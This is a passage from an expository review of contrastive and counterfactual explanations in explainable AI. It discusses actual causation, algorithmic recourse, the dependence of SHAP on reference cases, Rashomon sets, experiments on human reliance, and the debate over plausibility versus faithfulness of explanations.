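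The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of one particular event. In Halpern's later version, a fact is an actual cause of an event if it passes three tests:

1. The fact is true and the event happened.
2. The event would not have happened if the fact had been different, possibly while some other variables kept the values they actually had.
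3. The fact has no superfluous parts.

Ana's address passes the tests. She lives in area A and the lender refused her, but she would have scored 50 if she lived elsewhere. Her income and her 5 years in the job pass too. Her clean payment record fails the second test, because no other number of missed payments would have got her the loan. The combination "She lives in area A and earns 40,000 euros" fails the third test, because either half alone is enough.

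The clause about other variables covers cases where a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a clerk checks every application that the computer accepts, and would have rejected Ana's because she forgot to sign it. Changing only her address would then not have got her the loan. But the clerk never saw her application, and if we hold that fact constant and change her address, she gets the loan. Her address is therefore an actual cause. The missing signature is not, since signing the application would have changed nothing.

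An actual cause answers the question "Why P?". *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) builds on Lipton's Difference Condition to extend the definition of actual cause to questions that contrast P with a foil, Q. The paper distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", which asks about one case and an outcome that did not occur, from "Why P here but Q there?", which asks about two cases that both occurred. The answer to either question is a pair of values for the same input, one from each side of the comparison.

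Miller's example is a program that identifies insects and spiders from a table of features. According to the table, a bee has 6 legs, 5 eyes, a stinger and 4 wings, and a fly has 6 legs, 5 eyes, no stinger and 2 wings. Someone asks why the program called a picture a bee rather than a fly. Miller's definition works roughly like this:

1. Find the causes of the actual answer. The legs, eyes, stinger and wings all count, because with a different value for any of them the program would not have answered "bee".
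2. Imagine a picture that the program would have called a fly, and find the causes of that answer.
3. Remove whatever the two have in common, here the legs and eyes.
4. Keep everything that is left: a stinger instead of none, and 4 wings instead of 2.

The steps are the same for "Why did the program call this picture a bee but that one a fly?", except that the fly picture is real rather than imagined. The two cases may also involve different programs. Suppose Ana applied to a lender twice in one month. The lender accepted her the first time, then added the deduction for area A and refused her the second time. Nothing about Ana explains the contrast, so the answer consists of the old formula and the new one.

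Miller also proves a result that bears on the dispute over whether contrastive questions are special. The same causes answer "Why a bee rather than a fly?" and "Why a bee, given that it had to be a bee or a fly?" Adding a foil therefore works like assuming that only the two named outcomes were possible.

The definition works well for bees because the table has only one row for flies. There are many ways to score 50, so "Why did you refuse me rather than accept me?" still has several correct answers, including all three of Ana's. Miller says it is difficult to argue that any such definition is the correct one. He shows instead that his has properties philosophers expect of an explanation, such as that swapping in the values from the other case produces the other outcome. He also assumes that whoever gives the explanation knows the causal model, which is easy with a table of insects and much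 harder with a large neural network.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

"With an income of 46,000 euros, Ana would have got the loan" is true because of how the formula adds up points, but it leaves out what earning that much would involve. If she takes it as advice and moves to a job that pays 46,000 euros, her years in the current job fall to 0 and her score becomes 46 + 0 − 0 − 6 = 40, lower than before. The new job would have to pay 56,000 euros for her to reach 50. If she stays in her current job and gets a raise of 1,000 euros a year, she reaches 50 after two years (42 + 14 − 0 − 6), a year sooner than in the counterfactual about time in the job.

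Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem. An applicant told only to earn more may not know that the lender also counts how long she has held her job, so she may see no reason to stay in it.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method treats the inputs as independent, but replied that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes, and that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to the public. The reply is convincing for mistakes. If the lender had typed 40,000 for an income that was really 46,000, correcting the figure would not change Ana's 5 years, and she would get the loan. The reply is less convincing when people use the explanation to plan what to do.

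Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore replace the search for the nearest altered application with a search for the cheapest set of actions. They treat each action as an intervention in a causal model of the applicant's world and calculate its side effects before running the lender's model. In their example, a woman or man with a salary of 75,000 dollars and 25,000 dollars in the bank applies for a loan. The lender requires the salary plus five times the balance to reach 225,000 dollars, and this applicant has only 200,000. The usual counterfactuals are a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so the calculation goes as follows:

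1. Work out what is particular to the applicant. Thirty per cent of 75,000 is 22,500, so 2,500 dollars of the balance come from something else.
2. Make the change. The salary rises to 85,000 dollars.
3. Work out what follows. The balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000 dollars, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

A raise of 10,000 dollars is therefore enough, rather than the 25,000 in the counterfactual. Side effects can also make the advice useless. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who follow a counterfactual recommendation to move a rice field uphill but gain nothing because it is colder there.

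Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit data. For 50 people whom a model had rated as risky, acting on ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the method's recommended actions with one type of model, and 65% more with another. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years, when he could have waited one year and asked for 800 dollars less. The method is designed to pick the actions that take the least effort, so ordinary counterfactuals could not have taken less. The percentages depend on how the researchers measured effort and on a causal model whose links they assumed and whose equations they estimated from the data. They acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known, which is a problem for anyone who recommends actions. Ordinary counterfactuals have the same problem, because reading one as advice means assuming that no input affects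 any other.

The usual methods leave out causes in the world, so Karimi and colleagues suggest calling the resulting explanations "contrastive" rather than "counterfactual". Living in area A lowers Ana's score, so it is a cause inside the model, but it doesn't follow that living there makes anyone less likely to repay a loan. The formula may deduct points for area A only because people with unstable jobs happen to live there.

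### The hidden foil in feature attribution

Feature attribution seems to answer a plain "Why?", with no foil. SHAP, for example, uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The program starts from a reference case and switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's own values, noting how much the score changes at each step. It does this for every possible order, or a sample of orders, and averages the results. With a formula as simple as the lender's, the order makes no difference:

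> contribution of an input = its weight × (the applicant's value − the reference value)

The reference value is the foil. The table compares Ana with the average applicant, who scores 50.5, and with the average accepted applicant, who scores 64.4. All figures are invented.

| Input | Ana | Average applicant | Contribution | Average accepted applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 40 | 45 | −5 | 52 | −12 |
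| Years in the job | 5 | 6 | −2 | 7 | −4 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0.5 | +5 | 0.1 | +1 |
| Lives in area A | yes | 25% do | −4.5 | 10% do | −5.4 |
| Total | | | −6.5 | | −20.4 |

Income and area A contribute about equally when Ana is compared with the average applicant, but income contributes more than twice as much as the area when she is compared with accepted applicants. If the lender compared her only with other residents of area A, the area would contribute nothing, although the lender took six points off for it. In each comparison, the contributions add up to the difference between Ana's score and the reference score.

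Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that several widely used attribution methods differ only in the reference cases they use. In one example, a model trained on data from the lending company Lending Club rejected a borrower with a high income. When the borrower's application was compared with all applications, income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio contributed nothing to the predicted risk of default. When it was compared with accepted applications, each contributed two or three percentage points. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both cases, so the comparison group did not change the main reason here, but it changed which other factors appeared to matter.

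An average over many reference cases can also hide a strong effect. In Merrick and Taly's model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day contributed very little on average, yet it made the largest contribution in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some reference cases and lowered it relative to others, so its contributions nearly cancelled out.

SHAP, as its inventors first defined it, fills in missing inputs with values that are typical given the known ones. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal company whose model accepts all men and no women, and whose data contain no women who are good at lifting. This version of SHAP gives sex and lifting ability equal credit for the hiring of a strong man, although the model ignores lifting ability, because everyone in the data who lifts well is a man.

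For decades, American lenders have had to choose a foil, because credit law requires them to give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. According to Barocas and colleagues, the official guidance, first published in 1985, suggests comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. These comparisons can produce different reasons, and the guidance permits both. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses applicants who passed as the reference group and calculates the contributions exactly, but notes that an exact total does not show that this group is appropriate.

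LIME's simple models are also reliable only within a limited range. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such approximations with Newtonian physics, which works for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An approximation that holds for a raise of 500 euros may be wrong for a raise of 10,000, and the person given the approximation usually isn't told its limits.

### Equally accurate models, different reasons

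Many models can predict almost equally well from the same data. Researchers call these models a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. For example, if income and rent rise and fall together, one model may rely on income and another on rent, and both may refuse the same people.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often the reasons for the same prediction differ between models. The study trained four models built from decision trees and one linear model on each of 24 datasets, then compared SHAP's rankings of the inputs for the cases on which all five models agreed. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. The tree-based models' rankings correlated more strongly with one another (0.68 on average) than with the linear model's (0.42). The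 models were only roughly equal in accuracy, with averages between 79% and 83%, and the linear one was the least accurate.

For 200 people whose income a tree-based and a linear model predicted identically, the main reasons for the tree-based model's predictions were marital status, family relationship and occupation, while those for the linear model's were education, sex and age. Both lists contain information about sex, because this dataset records family relationship with values such as "husband" and "wife", but someone checking for sex discrimination might worry about only the second list.

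Retraining the same type of model can also change the reasons given for a decision. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses two strongly correlated inputs, income and the ratio of debt to income. When the model is trained 20 times with different random starting numbers and no other changes, SHAP can rank income as the main reason about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. The paper proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. Averaging over many trained models helps, but the result describes the collection rather than the model that made the decision.

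Even when the model is fixed, SHAP can give several sets of reasons for the same decision, because programs often estimate SHAP values from random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that the reasons for one credit refusal varied substantially from run to run, although the prediction had a high confidence score.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared five credit models and found that any two shared, on average, 86% of their ten most important inputs, as ranked by SHAP. These rankings cover all borrowers together, however, and the reasons for individual applicants' results may differ more between models. Explanation methods agreed less than models did, and the input that LIME ranked first came eleventh under SHAP.

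Explanations of two different models can disagree and both be faithful. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that attributions should differ when models work differently inside, since they can then help a developer choose between models that make the same predictions. That seems right, though if two runs on the same model give different reasons, at least one of them is inaccurate. But when many models make the same predictions, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary model among them. An applicant could learn exactly why one model refused her, while another model, just as good, could have refused her for a different reason.

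### Why this word rather than that one?

Explanations of language models need a foil even more than explanations of credit models do, because a language model chooses each word from tens of thousands. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the old cabinet" with "are". A plain attribution mixes the evidence for a verb, for the plural and for the present tense. Contrasting "are" with "is" isolates the evidence for the plural, while contrasting it with "were" isolates the evidence for the tense. The model gives every possible next word a score, so a program can subtract the foil's score from the chosen word's, then delete or replace each earlier word and measure how the gap changes. If replacing "keys" with "key" puts "is" ahead, "keys" explains the choice of "are" over "is". Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig proposed such contrastive explanations in 2022 and found them better than plain attributions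 at identifying the words that matter grammatically. The method explains one choice between two words at a time, and a reply of several hundred words contains hundreds of such choices.

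## Do such explanations help the people who receive them?

A reader can learn nothing from an explanation even when it meets a precise definition of a contrast or a cause. Researchers can find out whether an explanation helps by asking people how well they understood it, or by setting them a task. In some tasks, people predict what the system will decide in a new case. In others, they make decisions themselves, either with the system's advice or after practising with it. How well people say they understood often disagrees with how well they do on the task, so it matters which one a researcher measured. The participants usually play someone who uses the system, such as a member of the lender's staff, rather than someone like Ana, whose application it scores.

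### Arguing against the answer people would have given

If people who ask why have a foil in mind, a system could try to guess that foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this idea with a task in which participants chose the best of seven exercises for an invented person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired. She is not very active, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes group activities indoors. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the system recommends Pilates. It has four parts:

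1. A task model picks the exercise to recommend, which is the fact. It scores each exercise on how well its intensity, benefits and setting suit the person, with weights that reproduce an expert's rankings.
2. A human model predicts what a typical person would choose, which is the foil. It uses the same kind of score, but its weights reproduce the choices of people who had no help.
3. A contrast module compares the two exercises on each aspect, by multiplying the expert's weight by the difference in how well they suit the person. Aspects on which they tie drop out, as the legs and eyes did when Miller compared a bee with a fly.
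4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the remaining differences into sentences and adds a little general knowledge, such as that Pilates stretches the muscles.

In Natalie's case, participants read that resistance training might build muscle better but that Pilates would do more for her flexibility.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 American adults online and kept 628 of them, after excluding people who answered very quickly or slowly or seemed to have misunderstood the task. Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 with one version of the system, then five more alone. The researchers set the system's recommendations so that 10 of the 14 were correct. They measured learning by the score on the last five tasks, adjusted for the score on the first five.

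| Group | What participants saw in the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | The task only | 32% | |
| One-sided explanation | The recommendation and all the reasons for it | 39% | 58% |
| Predicted foil | The recommendation compared with what "many people" would choose | 47% | 58% |
| Random foil | The same, but with an exercise picked at random as the foil | 41% | 54% |
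| Own answer as foil | After answering, the recommendation compared with their own answer | 43% | 59% |

The predicted-foil group learned significantly more than the group with one-sided explanations. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation (0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.60), or less than half a question in a test of five. While learning, the predicted-foil group got 56% of the 14 tasks right, which was not significantly different from the one-sided group's 58%. The gap in learning between the predicted-foil group and the group without AI was larger, at 0.65 standard deviations, but it may overstate the system's benefit because the researchers describe excluding people with very low scores only from the groups that had AI help.

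The reason the predicted foil worked is less clear. If explanations help by addressing the reader's own foil, the participants whose own answers served as foils should have learned the most. They scored 43%, which was not significantly different from either the predicted-foil group or the one-sided group. The advantage of a predicted foil over a random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), meaning a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eleven if the choice of foil made no difference. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was a fairly sensible suggestion here, whereas a random medical treatment might be absurd. They also think a model of each individual user would predict foils better than their model of the average person.

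Across all the groups with AI help, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. Participants who answered first and then read why the system's choice was better learned about as much as the predicted-foil group, but felt less competent and less free.

The final five tasks came right after the practice, so the scores don't measure how long the learning lasts. Exercise also offers many simple facts to learn. Buçinca and colleagues expect that people might learn less in a task such as hiring, where there are fewer such facts.

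### Popular explanations

Earlier experiments compared types of explanation directly. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, told 127 people about an imaginary app that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app considers the person's weight, sex, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether they have eaten. Participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also read what would have changed the answer (with 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit). A second group read a causal explanation (John is over the limit because he drank 4 units), and a control group read only that John was over the limit. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without seeing the app's answers.

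Over both rounds, the counterfactual group got 63.6% of cases right, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Guessing between "over" and "under" would get half right. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it amounts to about two cases in 40.

The ratings differed much more. On scales from 8 to 40, the counterfactual group gave the explanations 27.8 for satisfaction and the app 26.2 for trust. The causal group gave 22.8 and 20.2, which were lower than the control group's ratings, though not significantly. People clearly preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones, but predicted the app's decisions hardly any better with them.

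The causal explanations were at a disadvantage because they contained less information. "Because he drank 4 units" doesn't show where the limit lies, whereas the counterfactual shows that 3 units would have been low enough. Later experiments with the same app removed the numbers. Participants read either that a woman would have been under the limit if she had drunk fewer units, or that she was over it because she drank many. Some participants used a made-up app about chemical safety instead. The 177 people in the first of these experiments still found counterfactuals more helpful, but they predicted the apps' decisions equally well after either kind of explanation. They got 66% right for the drinking app and 56% for the chemical app, so what they already knew about alcohol made more difference than the wording.

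In a second experiment, 173 other people had to decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical themselves. Counterfactuals now gave a small advantage overall, but "because" explanations helped more in the cases with a bad outcome. People may learn most from an explanation that mentions the danger, whichever form it takes.

Warren and colleagues also found that participants did better on cases that depended on a category, such as a full or empty stomach, than on cases that depended on a quantity, such as weight or drinking time. Participants improved from the first round to the second only on categories. Counterfactual explanations of loan decisions often concern quantities, such as income. Warren and colleagues suggest that applicants may find it easier to understand that their credit score needs to go from bad to good than that it needs to rise from 3.4 to 4.6.

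They also discuss an earlier test of an imaginary system that advised people with diabetes on their insulin dose. Participants who read contrastive rules became better at identifying the factor behind the advice and felt that they understood the system better. But they were no better at predicting its advice than people given no explanation, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Each part of the test had only 45 people, split into three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. By contrast, Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals improved people's predictions without reliably increasing their trust, according to *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025).

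### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual usually gives one alternative value, as in "the predicted price would have been higher if the house had 120 square metres of floor space". It could instead give a range, such as 115 to 140 square metres, so that people also learn which values the statement holds for. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment with 236 people to compare both kinds of counterfactual with feature attribution and with no explanation.

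In the first part, participants saw ten facts about a house and the AI's estimate of its price, along with an explanation unless they were in the control group. They then estimated the true price. People who saw ranges came significantly closer to the true price than the control group, but people who saw single counterfactuals or feature attributions did not.

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, so their comparisons don't support their conclusion that ranges are superior to the others. Single counterfactuals did better than the control group, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), so they may be about as useful as ranges.

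In the second part, participants estimated prices without the AI and guessed what it would predict. No group did significantly better than the others at either task. In the third part, they could leave the estimate to the AI or make it themselves, and the people who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than the control group did. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts. Choosing the AI was generally sensible, because people made larger errors when they relied on themselves.

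In the first part, the AI's estimate was on the screen, so the people who saw ranges may have come closer to the true price only because they stayed closer to that estimate. That would explain why they gained nothing once the estimate was gone.

### Following wrong advice

Relying on a system helps only when the system is right. Ideally, an explanation would lead a loan officer to accept good advice and reject bad advice, but one that only makes advice more convincing will lead the officer to accept more of both.

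*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 107 experiments published between 2000 and 2025. Most of those that measured acceptance found that explanations made people more willing to accept a system's advice. Explanations improved people's performance on their task in some experiments, but made no difference or worsened it in others, for instance because people had too much to read or because the explanation reinforced what they already believed. In one experiment, people who could work out what a model would predict still missed its mistakes when they were shown a lot of information. Understanding how a system works may therefore not be enough to notice when it goes wrong.

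The review sorts and compares findings but doesn't calculate an average effect, so it gives no estimate of how much a typical explanation helps. Reinhard and colleagues call the evidence on contrastive explanations "scarce", although researchers often recommend them. Most of the experiments took place online, and few took place in real workplaces. Many used a mock-up instead of a working AI system. A mock-up lets researchers decide exactly when the system makes a mistake, but nobody loses a loan or receives the wrong treatment because of that mistake.

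Two experiments on explanation by example had very different results. In one, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI's help. Feature attributions did not improve their decisions and made them more likely to follow wrong predictions. Participants did better than either people or the AI alone when the explanation was instead two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. An example could show that the AI had been wrong about a similar case, which gave participants a good reason to doubt its current prediction.

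Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested explanations that used feature attributions, examples or both with 274 people. None of these helped people rely on the AI more appropriately than advice without an explanation. People who saw explanations that included examples relied more on wrong advice, although the examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand.

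Thinking aloud may explain part of the conflict, because it makes people consider each example instead of glancing at it. Chen and colleagues' participants were also unusual. They had volunteered through Twitter and a technology company's message boards, and almost three quarters called themselves experts in machine learning or frequent users of it. Casolin and colleagues' result probably better reflects what happens when ordinary users receive examples without being encouraged to think about them.

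Casolin and colleagues also had a better way of measuring reliance. Suppose a loan officer approves a bad loan after an AI recommended it. If she would have approved it anyway, the recommendation made no difference. Casolin and colleagues therefore asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. This makes it possible to calculate two rates:

- how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's correct one
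- how often people who start with a correct answer keep it when the AI is wrong

A good explanation should raise both. An explanation that only makes people more obedient raises the first and lowers the second.

In the exercise experiment, participants followed wrong advice more than half the time. Some would have made the same choices without advice, because the wrong recommendations were exercises that untrained people tend to choose. Comparing participants with the group that had no AI is therefore a fairer way to measure the effect of the advice. On tasks where the AI was wrong, participants with AI help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for those without it. Contrastive explanations did not significantly reduce how often people followed wrong advice.

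People may follow wrong advice because checking it takes effort. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce reliance on wrong advice if they were easy enough to understand, and that people used explanations more when good performance paid more. Buçinca and colleagues' participants earned about 2.70 dollars each, a weak incentive to study 14 explanations carefully. A doctor choosing a treatment has a much stronger incentive, and knowledge that volunteers lack, but she might not do better. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts often relied on AI in much the same way as other people. Their own experiment did not test whether experts would also learn from contrastive explanations in their field.

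### Evidence for and against

Miller later proposed that systems should often show people the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending an answer. In Ana's case, a loan officer might see that her clean payment record counts in favour of lending, and that her income, address and slightly short time in the job count against it. The officer would then decide without seeing a verdict from the program.

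Buçinca and colleagues mention two relevant tests. In one, a language model helped people check factual claims by giving them reasons why each claim might be true or false. They relied less on the model's wrong answers than people who read only one side. In the other, people could try out different hypotheses and see how well the evidence fitted each. They seemed not to mind this, whereas people generally dislike a system that criticises a decision they have already made.

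The exercise experiment also showed people two options, but they followed wrong advice about as often as with a one-sided explanation. One reason may be that when the recommendation was wrong, the predicted foil was wrong too, so comparing them could not lead anyone to the right exercise. Participants who answered before seeing the advice sometimes had the right exercise in mind, but the system then showed them reasons to prefer its own choice. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this was persuasive enough to cancel out the usual benefit of deciding first. In the fact-checking test, by contrast, people also read the case against the model's answer.

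## Should explainable AI be modelled on how people explain things to each other?

Contrastive explanations have had modest results in experiments, but the argument for them predates most of those experiments and covers much more than contrast. Tim Miller, the computer scientist behind the bee-and-fly definition, surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that AI researchers should build on this work instead of starting from their own ideas of a good explanation.

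### Miller's argument

Miller draws four main findings from the survey:

- Explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another.
- Explanations are selective. People expect one or two causes out of many, and their choice of causes follows certain biases.
- Causes matter more than probabilities. A statistic seldom satisfies someone who asks why, unless a cause that explains the statistic comes with it.
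- Explanations are social. Whoever gives one adapts it to what they think the listener already believes.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a machine's decision is for a person, and it works only if that person understands it.
2. People have habits and expectations about explanations, and they apply them to machines as well as to each other.
3. Philosophers and psychologists have studied these habits for decades, while most AI researchers rely on intuition.
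4. The experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful.
5. AI researchers should therefore base explanations on this research and test them on people.

To support the third premise, Miller and colleagues checked the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers on the topic, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, five did, and one cited an article the team couldn't find. They credited only one paper, a survey, with building on such research. Fourteen papers had a testable method, and four of these tested it with data on human behaviour.

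Mittelstadt and colleagues later reported that none of the papers had used social science, which overstates the result. Miller and colleagues called their check a light scan and meant it only as an illustration. The check also counted citations, which are a poor measure of whether researchers thought about users. The LIME paper scored zero, although it included several experiments with people.

The conclusion covers three tasks a lender faces in explaining why it refused Ana: choosing which question to answer, deciding what to tell her, and checking whether the explanation is any good. The case for learning from human explanation is different for each task.

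### Choosing the question

Miller's case is most convincing here, because only people can reveal what they want to know. He cites studies by Lim and Dey in which users of software that responds to its surroundings often asked why it had *not* done something. The lender's formula doesn't show whether Ana is thinking of Ben, Carla or David.

The lender usually doesn't know either. Miller accepts that people often leave the foil unstated and that getting it from them may be difficult or impossible. Reading "Why did you refuse me?" as "Why did you refuse me rather than not refuse me?" doesn't help, because a full answer would have to list every cause. Miller suggests that a program could infer the foil from what would normally have happened, or even from gestures and eye movements. A lender could more simply ask Ana what she wants to compare her case with. Guessing the foil has limited support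 so far, since a predicted foil was not clearly better than a random one in the exercise experiment.

Even a lender that knows the foil may answer the wrong question. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, complains that AI researchers use "contrastive" to mean "counterfactual". If Ana asks why the lender refused her rather than Ben, the answer is a fact about their two applications, that she lives in area A. If the lender replies, "You would have got the loan with an income of 46,000 euros", it is telling her what would have had to change, and she could wrongly conclude that Ben earns more than she does.

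People in different roles also want different explanations. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that the builders of a system want to know whether it works as intended, while the people it makes decisions about want to know whether it treats them fairly or what they could do differently next time. An auditor may want the whole formula, with no foil. These differences limit Miller's argument more than they refute it, because he is writing about everyday explanations of particular decisions.

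On pragmatic theories, an explanation has to be a good answer for someone to give to a particular audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts these with theories on which an explanation is just the correct answer to a question. Páez points out that a doctor or parole officer who uses a model isn't supposed to become a computer scientist, so the explanation has to suit the user's knowledge and available time. He found no experiments on how long people need to understand the usual simplified models. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, worry that researchers from different fields will misunderstand one another if each has a different audience and purpose in mind. They propose a common framework in which researchers state their audience and purpose.

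If a good explanation is whatever suits the audience, a comforting falsehood might qualify. Páez avoids this by requiring simplified models to be as faithful as possible, with their limits fully disclosed. He also rejects van Fraassen's theory of explanation because he thinks it lacks any objectivity. Kitcher and Salmon made a similar objection with their astrology example.

Some people who ask for an explanation may not need one. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that people usually want to understand a model for some further aim, such as making sure it is reliable or doesn't discriminate, and that there are often other ways to achieve that aim. A lender can test a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with actual repayments, without understanding the model. But an accuracy figure won't help Ana discover that the lender typed in the wrong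 income for her. Krishnan's argument doesn't show that nobody needs explanations, but it is a good reason to ask what an explanation is for before designing one.

### Deciding what to say

Research on people is a less reliable guide to the content of an explanation, because the content has to be true of a machine. Suppose Ana asks why she loses six points for living in area A, and the lender replies that borrowers there have defaulted more often. If Miller's third finding is right, she will want to know why they default more often. But if an algorithm derived the deduction from past loans, perhaps nobody at the lender knows the reason.

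Miller's example has the same problem. In his imaginary conversation, someone asks a program how it knows that spiders have eight legs. The program answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". This answer is a statistic, and it may be the most accurate one available.

People also explain each other's actions by giving reasons for them, but a model may not have reasons. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle, who argue that people assign human traits to artificial agents and so will expect the same kinds of explanation from them. A lender could meet that expectation by telling Ana that its program was worried about her income, but this would be false because the program is a formula and can't worry.

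Such expectations can mislead people even when an explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined programs that classify texts in two steps. The first part selects some words, and the second part classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words look like a perfect explanation because the second part uses nothing else, but the first part may already have made the decision.

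In their invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The first part of the program has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it selects "disappointed", which reliably leads the second part to classify the review as negative. Readers will think the program made an innocent mistake about "disappointed", when "Iran" caused the negative classification.

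Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for hidden signals in three real systems of this type. They trained another program to predict how each system had classified news articles, using only the positions of the selected words. Its predictions were correct 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The positions therefore carried some information about the decision, although this doesn't prove that the systems used it.

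They propose reversing the order, so that the program first classifies the whole text and then looks for words that produce the same classification on their own. People naturally take highlighted words to be evidence for the decision, and with this design they are right. Jacovi and Goldberg use social science to predict how readers will interpret an explanation, then change the system to make that interpretation true. This seems a better use of the research than making machines imitate human reasons. But the design doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. If "disappointed" is enough for a negative classification, the program can highlight it and leave out "Iran".

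Another dispute concerns the simple models, such as LIME's, that researchers fit to complicated ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that these resemble scientific models more than everyday explanations. They give the example of someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. She will assume it is a bee that has lost a wing if she is told it has three, but she may decide it is a fly if she is told it has two. She will think it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. A method that gives legs and wings one fixed weight each cannot describe this way of thinking.

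Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such a model to a do-it-yourself kit. An expert can ask it "what if" questions and work out a contrastive explanation, but an applicant needs someone to give her one directly.

Páez takes the opposite view. He thinks nobody can give a true causal explanation of a decision by a very complex model, so people have to understand it through simplifications, as they do in science. A metro map distorts distances and tunnel routes, but it is useful if its lines, stations and connections are correct. He also argues that understanding one decision requires some grasp of the whole model. Someone who knows only that greenhouse gases warm the earth cannot work out how a huge volcanic eruption would affect the temperature. Similarly, if Ana knows only that 46,000 euros would have been enough, she cannot work out how changing jobs would affect her score.

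Both sides agree that users must know where a simplification stops being reliable, and this is the most important practical point. Metro passengers know from experience not to measure walking distances on the map, but someone who receives a LIME explanation lacks the experience to know where it becomes unreliable.

### Checking whether it worked

An explanation can convince people and still be false. Miller writes in his survey that if a system's explanations are meant to create trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. He acknowledges that the explainer and the listener then have different goals.

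Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must test plausibility and faithfulness separately. They imagine a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning that the program never used.

Asking people whether an explanation is faithful doesn't work, because anyone who knew how the model reached its decision wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring how well people perform with the explanation doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting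 would be unrelated to how the system reached its answers.

Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness on the model itself. For example, they can delete the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important and see whether the decision changes. They can also replace the model's parameters with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot have described the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a check is useful only if it could show that the explanation is wrong.

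These tests also depend on assumptions. Under one test, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. This assumes that the two models work in the same way, but models in a Rashomon set often don't. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, so they want researchers to measure *how* faithful an explanation is for a particular task or type of case.

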